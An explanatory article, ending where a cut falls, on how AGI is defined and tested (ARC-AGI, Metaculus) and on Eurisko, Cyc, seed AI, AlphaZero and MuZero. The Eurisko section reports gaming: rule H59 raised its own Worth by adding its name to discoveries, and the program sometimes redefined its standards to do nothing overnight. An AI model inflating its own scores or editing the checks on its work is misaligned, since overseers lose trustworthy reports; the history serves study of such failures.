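# Whether a newly designed AI system can match humans at any task, and how narrow systems become general

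## What counts as human-equivalent, and how it is tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers instead built narrow systems, each for one kind of task. One program played chess and another read handwritten digits, but neither could do both. People in the field have repeatedly expected this to change in one of two ways. Somebody might find a new design, perhaps of modest size, that matches people at every task. Or a narrow system might become general, either because its builders keep extending it or through bootstrapping, in which the system uses its existing abilities to gain new ones.

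Both expectations depend on what "matches people" means, and researchers disagree about that. The disagreement has financial consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft has the right to put OpenAI's technology into products first until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and under terms agreed in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any such declaration. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history. Brockman did not say that the model had passed a test for AGI.

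### The parts of a learning system

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, suppose someone uses a straight line to predict the rent of a flat from its floor area, rent = a × area + b. The choice of a straight line is the architecture, the fixed plan of which computations the model does and how they connect. The numbers a and b are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit known rents. A neural network chains together many steps of multiplying and adding, and may have anywhere from thousands of parameters to more than a trillion. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, share an architecture called the transformer, which dates from 2017. An engineer can make a transformer a thousand times larger, or train it on protein sequences instead of English, without changing its architecture.

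Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For transformers, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per word-piece of text, so a model with a billion parameters that reads twenty billion word-pieces takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Developers of language models begin with pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They later train it for particular uses, such as answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A chess program, for instance, plays many games, scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts its parameters to make the moves that led to wins more likely, with no expert games to copy.

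Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves a model at another, as when practice at writing programs also makes it better at arithmetic word problems. To find out which part of a system produces a result, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or swap one part and measure the difference. If a chess program drops from master to beginner when they switch off its look-ahead, most of its skill depended on the look-ahead. Claims for a new architecture depend heavily on ablations because a new system usually also comes with new data and training methods that could also explain its results.

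### Doing a task and learning one

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions of human-level AI by whether a machine must do tasks straight away or be able to learn them. A new hire at a bakery who has never made a croissant would fail the first requirement, but may meet the second by making them as well as anyone after two weeks.

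The boldest recent claim about what AI can do comes from a comment in the journal Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They first reject requirements they consider excessive, arguing that a generally intelligent being need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain does or outdo people. Their remaining criteria are breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

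Chen and colleagues then weigh evidence in three tiers, as Johnson explains in the university's account of the comment. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which few people make either. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had met the lower two tiers, and that nobody requires more of an individual human before granting them general intelligence. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reaches the same conclusion from breadth alone. Sloan argues that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had one purpose, while training on human writing made a vast range of uses possible.

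*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave a less favorable assessment of models of nearly the same generation. It measures models against the abilities of a well-educated adult, and it scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Newer models have replaced both, but the reason they fell short is still of interest. Their abilities were "jagged", strong wherever knowledge counts and very weak at storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues excuse gaps because people have gaps too. That seems fair for most gaps but less so for this one, since a worker who remembers nothing from one week to the next may do many tasks but will learn few. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply to the Nature comment, objects instead that the comment's argument shifts from general intelligence to AGI and that the question is a bigger problem than the answer.

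In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how much the new task differs from the old ones. If two players reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs Chollet's tests, similarly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

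Chen and colleagues hold that speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but are not part of it, whereas ARC Prize makes efficiency half of its definition. The argument for ARC Prize's view is that no training data can cover a job that does not exist yet, so a machine that only does what it already knows falls behind people as soon as the work changes. The counterargument is that a machine that did every current job would be human-equivalent for most practical purposes, even if it had learned inefficiently.

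Whether a machine does a task "as efficiently" as a person also depends on the unit of measurement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that people in its tests cost about $12.78 in pay per game attempted, or less than a tenth of a cent counting only the brain's energy, priced as electricity. A machine could need fewer tries than a person and still cost far more. The comparison also depends on where counting starts, because adults come to a new game with decades of experience and language models come with pretraining.

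### How wide "any task" is

Goldfeder and colleagues also sort definitions by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid tasks and many paid ones. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has spoken of cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. For a comparison with people, the most useful sense of "unrestricted" is any task people do, with no list fixed in advance. The comparison also depends on whether the standard is a typical capable person or the best specialist in every field, a much higher standard that no human has ever met.

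Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who forecasts human-level AI on very modest hardware, proposes a single test instead of a list of tasks: the AI must found a company and grow it into a billion-dollar business without human help. This tests both what the AI can already do and how well it learns, because a founder keeps running into unforeseen problems. However, very few people could pass, and it would be hard to tell from a failure which ability the AI lacked.

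At the widest scope, anything at all, mathematics gets in the way. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, compares two search methods A and B that never try the same point twice. Let f range over every possible problem, and let d be the series of results a method has found after m tries. Then

Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B).

Any two methods do equally well when their performance is summed over all problems, so whatever one gains over the other on some problems it loses on others. A related result covers learning from examples. Suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight settings, and the lamp may be on or off at each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. A learner sees what happens at seven settings and has to predict the eighth. Two wirings fit what it has seen, one with the lamp on at the last setting and one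 with it off. If all wirings are equally likely, no method can predict the last setting better than a coin flip.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out matching humans on human tasks. It averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, and human tasks are a tiny, orderly part of that space. Electricians, for example, do not wire houses at random, so a learner that favours simple wirings will do well in real houses and badly only in houses nobody builds. The theorem also applies to human brains, so if it ruled out competence across the range of human tasks, humans could not be competent at them either.

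Goldfeder and colleagues go further, concluding from it that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. A system with a finite energy budget has less for each task as it takes on more, and in practice training on one task can harm performance on another that uses the same parameters (negative transfer). This is a reasonable argument that a specialized system will be best at folding proteins. But it does not rule out one system reaching human level at both tasks, especially as unaided humans are poor at predicting how proteins fold.

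One of its co-authors, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, had started a public argument about general intelligence in December 2025, which The Decoder recounts in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people feel general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

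Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and the large models behind current AI products could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can compute anything computable). On chess, he was impressed that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that even if the brain is such a machine, its limited time and memory let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

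The two agree on the facts more than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialise, but they differ over whether an ability that exists only with unlimited resources should be called "general". Neither position counts against human-equivalent AI. LeCun and his co-authors propose a goal beyond equivalence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, but they doubt that a single architecture will achieve it.

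### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters need criteria that other people can check, and two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have become common reference points. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The other concerns a "general" system, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces its criteria. Both questions require one unified system to meet every criterion. Several criteria involve the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

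| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret (Winograd schemas) | 75% in every subject of a broad exam set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or code | The 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
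| Acting | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complex model car from written instructions |

These lists are fixed, so a system could meet every requirement on them and still fail at ordinary work. Only the video game requirement limits how much the machine may practice.

Both questions remain open. In October 2026, the Metaculus estimates were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system (range September 2026 to November 2029) and 8 November 2030 for the general one (range March 2028 to October 2036). The estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* later moved to 15 April 2030. A year earlier, the general estimate was June 2033, so it has moved about three years earlier.

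The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved by only six weeks, from 17 October 2027, which is odd given how much models improved in between. Johnson notes that judges in one Turing test had already taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in March 2025. The date has probably moved so little partly because forecasters are guessing when somebody will give one system these particular tests in the prescribed form.

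### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet responded to the weakness of fixed lists by designing a test that nobody can prepare for task by task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then draw the output for a new input, with two attempts allowed. In a simple task, every input might show several shapes on a black background, and every output might show only the largest shape, flipped left to right.

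Each task has its own rule. Solving it requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or of counting, which children typically have before the age of four. It requires no language or facts about the world. The example pairs also allow test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters on a task's examples before answering that task.

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. It has public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks that the organisers keep off the internet and use to verify scores, and 120 fully private tasks for the final competition. Testing a commercial model requires sending it the semi-private tasks, so they could still leak.

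"Humans can solve it" means different things for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. A typical person averages 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post. A machine that scores 60% on this test has therefore matched a typical person, but it would need 100% to match the panel as a whole.

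ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by playing, then plan how to win. Later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that feeds it each screen, keeps its notes and carries out its moves.

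ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, even after the model passed the human baseline, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, likewise expected the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes. If an agent takes more actions on a level than the human baseline, its credit falls with the square of the ratio, so taking twice as many actions earns about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more toward the score. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions on each level among those who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up on a level, the standard is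 a typical successful first-time player, who is somewhat better than a typical person.

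## Eurisko and Cyc, programs meant to extend themselves

Douglas Lenat tried to build programs that could explore unfamiliar subjects on their own, decades before tests like ARC-AGI existed. The first, the Automated Mathematician (AM), was his doctoral project at Stanford University in 1976 and worked only in elementary mathematics. He intended its successors, Eurisko and Cyc, to keep extending their own abilities.

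### How AM searched for mathematics

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, but no theorem to prove. The heuristics were rules of thumb for what to try next and how to judge the result. One was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to make a more general version of a concept that had few examples. Each concept was a record with labelled slots for its definition, examples and so on. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for it. It took the highest-rated task, ran the rules that applied, and added any new tasks and concepts they produced.

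The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how Lenat's program AM got from sets to prime numbers. The union of sets led to addition, and addition to multiplication. A rule favouring the inverses of interesting operations then led from multiplication to divisors, and a rule favouring extreme cases picked out the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. AM also arrived at theorems such as unique factorization, which states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

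After about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to below 10%, and AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the rules for sets, while AM had moved on to arithmetic. He added some new rules by hand, but they raised the share only slightly.

### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat next tried to let the program improve its own rules. In Eurisko, each rule was stored as a record with slots, the same way as a mathematical concept, so rules could modify other rules. Each rule also had a Worth score between 0 and 1000, which rose or fell depending on how well the rule performed.

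*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program tried to generalize one of its rules, H12. The rule had succeeded many times, and another rule recommended generalizing anything that succeeds often, so Eurisko added "generalize H12" to its task list. When Eurisko reached that task, a third rule made a copy of H12 in which OR replaced the AND joining the conditions in its quick test for relevance. The copy passed the quick test much more often, because meeting any one condition was now enough. But it was truly relevant no more often than the original, so Eurisko deleted it.

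Eurisko then wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, and another prohibited generalizing the quick test at all. Since most of these rules were probably too strict, Eurisko applied each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent. Eurisko did improve how it learns, but only slightly, since all it gained was rules against certain edits.

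Rules could also raise their scores without doing anything useful. A new rule called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat later found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards didn't work while rules could edit all of Eurisko's code, so Lenat finally blocked rules from editing a small part of it. Another new rule was to delete every rule that the machine had written, but the problem ended when Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first. On some nights, Eurisko changed its standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

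### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat's best-known success with Eurisko was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about fifty settings, so nobody could test every possible fleet. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts by hand, such as armor and types of gun, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles between versions, and drew new design rules from the differences between winners and losers. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time.

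The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. The second left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1.

The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko had adopted the idea after a lifeboat happened to survive a simulated battle. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out that this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, as often as needed, and his opponent surrendered. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and published them only about a week before the event. But some of Eurisko's design rules still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme solutions, and it won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored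 ships. The organizers then asked Lenat not to come back.

Lenat did much of the work himself. He read the results after about every twelve hours of running time, removed rules he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. He did not report any test separating his contribution from Eurisko's, such as a run without his corrections, so the split is only his impression.

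Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes, as Lenat acknowledged. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. People could find such designs too. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. Housman (1982) wrote in draft rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that "Rocks" had won the first year's tournaments and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile.

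Eurisko's results in other fields were uneven. In chip design, it produced a compact three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions at once. It never played Go well. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of those were valuable new rules, but none was both powerful and specific to the field. Lenat concluded that Eurisko's method suits subjects that people have barely explored and that a computer can simulate, which excludes much human work.

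### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown explained the limits of both programs in 1984, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept's definition as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For instance, the definition of a "set of sets" checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that program gives "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. AM was altering these programs, and it did well because short Lisp programs often correspond to useful mathematics. Lenat admitted that this made its success look more like a fluke.

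The advantage shrank as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Heuristics were harder still, because many had conditions or actions longer than a page of Lisp, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat spent about six years dividing the rules into more and more specialized slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again. Eurisko found some of the new slots itself, about one for every seven new rules, but people still did much of the work of fitting the language to the subject.

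Lenat and Brown also conceded that the basic operations built into AM, such as judging whether two things were similar, contained a good deal of mathematical knowledge. This weakens the claim that general rules of discovery produced AM's results.

Eurisko produced new ideas for longer than AM but eventually stopped too, because its rules for making rules were useful only a dozen or so times. It was even worse at changing its own code. Its edits occasionally helped, but most were useless or harmful. Lenat reported that changes to the code controlling its overall operation had always caused bugs.

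Outside researchers found it hard to tell what had made AM work. Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984) used the program as an example of impressive work whose techniques remained obscure. Lenat never published the code of AM or Eurisko. Tom Dietterich, of Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. At MIT, Ken Haase rebuilt Eurisko as a program called Cyrano, which also got from sets to numbers, so at least that part of the method did not depend on Lenat's code. But the automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared, as Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987).

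### Cyc and common sense

Lenat came to believe that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of everyday knowledge. A doctor who thinks of an infection as an invading army might think of encircling it. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer this kind of knowledge. His staff would first do a very large amount of work entering common sense by hand. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to understand ordinary writing, it would bootstrap itself, learning the rest by reading and later by running its own experiments.

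Cyc stores its knowledge as statements in logic. From "Socrates is a human" and "if x is a human, then x is mortal", it can derive that Socrates is mortal. Many entries are too obvious for anyone to have written down. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat's progress report *CYC* said the project had so far taken a hundred person-years and produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered statements. An interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* noted that Lenat's estimate of the rules needed had risen from one million to two million and then four million. Lenat replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that 20 to 40 million more items had to be added over the next decade.

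His predicted dates also slipped. In 1990, he expected that by 1995 Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading. In 1995, he expected this within another ten years. In 2001, he predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007.

The main obstacle was understanding English. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", only knowledge of the world shows which kind of pen the writer means. Cyc therefore needed common sense to read, but Lenat was counting on reading to supply much of its knowledge. He believed that Cyc would be able to learn by reading once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. But in a 2006 test, only about half of the sentences that Cyc's software translated into logic were correct. In 2023, the year Lenat died, people were still checking each new statement by hand.

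By 2016, Lenat considered Cyc largely finished, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described the start of a commercial push. One project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. It required adding medical knowledge and a new interface to Cyc, which is how companies usually build software for a specialized job.

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which concludes that Cyc failed. Liu estimates that Cyc's final size was about 30 million statements, and that it cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That averages 15,000 statements per person-year, compared with 10,000 in Lenat's earlier report. If Cyc had learned to teach itself, the rate should have risen far more. The cost per statement fell about sevenfold after 2015, but this may be because business rules that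 customers have already written down are easier to enter than common sense.

Some researchers still want what Lenat was trying to build. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, propose a similar resource and write that the goal behind Cyc persists. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world. Large language models have since supported the view that AI needs broad knowledge, but they acquire it by training on text rather than from people entering it as logic.

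### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, shared Lenat's goal of self-improving AI but not his plan to enter common sense by hand. He coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Such a system might start with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond over many rewrites. Eurisko does not meet this definition because it needed regular corrections from Lenat, but it is an obvious forerunner, and the LessWrong entry cites Lenat's paper on it. Recent coding agents that edit their own software have made the idea practical to test.

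Yudkowsky discussed Eurisko in 2008, during his debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might advance. He argued that it ran out of steam because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Suppose each improvement makes r others possible on average. Starting with N improvements, the total is

N(1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r), if r is below 1.

Suppose each improvement leads directly to r more on average. If r is 0.5, a hundred improvements lead to only a hundred more before progress stops. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In Eurisko's mathematics runs, Lenat supplied fifty rules and the program found eleven valuable new ones, so r was about 0.2. Longer runs might have found more rules.

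Yudkowsky thought Eurisko gained little from changing itself because its changes were either blind or produced by simple fixed rules. He inferred that a seed AI would have to understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately, and he did not expect a simple program to be capable of this. He proposed building general intelligence from many specialized, interdependent processes, organized in five levels from code up to deliberation.

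## AlphaZero and MuZero, from one board game to many games

Eurisko never played Go well, and Lenat had to enter new concepts by hand for every field it worked in. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built a series of game-playing programs that needed less and less human knowledge, and the later ones played more games.

The series began with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board and try to surround territory. Go has far too many possible positions to search exhaustively, and it is hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead.

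### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. DeepMind first trained the move network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through reinforcement learning in games against itself. The program also looked ahead, partly by quickly playing positions out to the end of the game using patterns that people had designed. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016.

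The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that a system trained to copy experts may never get much better than they are.

They still gave the program the rules of Go and a method of scoring finished games. They also arranged its input as a 19 by 19 image, and turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the meaning of a Go position.

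### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with parameters θ. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and a value (v) from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). At first the parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through possible future moves. At each step it takes the move with the highest

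Q + k · P · √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P. As a move's visits add up, the second term shrinks and Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update Q for every move on the path.

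The search then gives each move a new probability in proportion to its visits. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visited them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The new probabilities, π, are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so the second move has replaced the first as the most probable.

The program plays both sides until the game ends. It then labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

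l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term equals 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the example it is about 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the two sets of probabilities matched. The third term keeps the parameters small so that the network does not just memorize its games.

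The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves for it to learn from. A new version of AlphaGo Zero's network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it took over generating training games.

Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger even after training. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games. The final version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability.

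Self-play avoids the problem that stopped Eurisko, whose changes to its own rules were mostly useless or harmful. In Go, search nearly always improves on the network's first guess, and the rules determine who won. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become too easy or too hard. But this requires a game that a computer can play millions of times and score without error.

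### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

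Master used the same learning method but started from human games. The match does not isolate the effect of those games, because Master also used human-designed features. For a better comparison, DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

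The architecture also mattered. DeepMind trained four different networks on the same set of games. Replacing the older design with one from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins roughly 97% of the time.

### Three games with one algorithm

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Neither game has the symmetry of Go, so DeepMind dropped the rotated and reflected training examples. It also changed the network to predict an expected result, because chess games are often drawn. The only settings that differed between the three games were the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random exploration.

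*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge that the researchers still supplied. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move. The researchers designed the grids that represented each game, including details such as whether a player could still castle. They also set a maximum game length and scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

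Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero's opponents were Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, both champion programs that relied on human-designed rules for judging positions.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
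| Match result | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | 91.2% of games won against Elmo | 61% of games won against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network was evidently much better than Stockfish at picking out the moves worth examining.

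The training times understate how much computation the project used. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 16 to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one chip, and the Go training comes to about 178 years. The finished player needed only a single machine with 4 TPUs. Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an analogy in his forecast of human-level AI.

AlphaZero also learned slowly by Chollet's measure, since its chess training took 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

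### MuZero and the missing rules

AlphaZero could look ahead only because it had the rules. Most real problems have no such rulebook: a robot cannot look up exactly what will happen if it pushes a cup. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, therefore built MuZero, which learns to predict the effects of its own moves. It has three parts that train together:

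- The first, h, turns what the program has observed into an internal state, s⁰ = h(observations).
- The second, g, takes a state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The third, f, works like AlphaZero's network and gives move probabilities and a value, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

During training, the model predicts five steps ahead from a recorded game, using the actions taken in that game. The loss adds up the errors in reward, value and move probabilities at each step, plus the same penalty on large parameters. The internal state only has to hold whatever helps predict those three quantities, so the loss doesn't require it to resemble a board.

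Inside its search, MuZero used a learned model instead of the rules given to AlphaZero. It learned to predict what follows from a move, which moves are possible and when a game is over. It was still given the legal moves for the real board position, and people still designed how it represented boards and moves. It also needed to practise on the real game, which supplied the scores.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the true rules even when MuZero searched about a hundred times longer than it had in training. MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training in each board game.

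MuZero also learned to play 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from the pictures on the screen. The researchers scaled each score so that random play counted as 0% and a human tester as 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, and it beat the previous best system on 42 of the 57 games. Training on each game took 12 hours on 40 TPUs.

Search helped MuZero less during play in Atari than in Go, but it helped a great deal during training. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with a standard one that uses no search, the system learned *Ms. Pac-Man* more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

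Despite its high median score, MuZero scored below the human tester on six games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored zero and the tester scored 4,753. The player has to climb, jump and avoid enemies for some time before earning any points, so a program that learns only from rewards has little to learn from if it never reaches the first one.

MuZero also needed far more practice than a person. For its main results, it trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that needed less data trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731%.

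### One algorithm but many players

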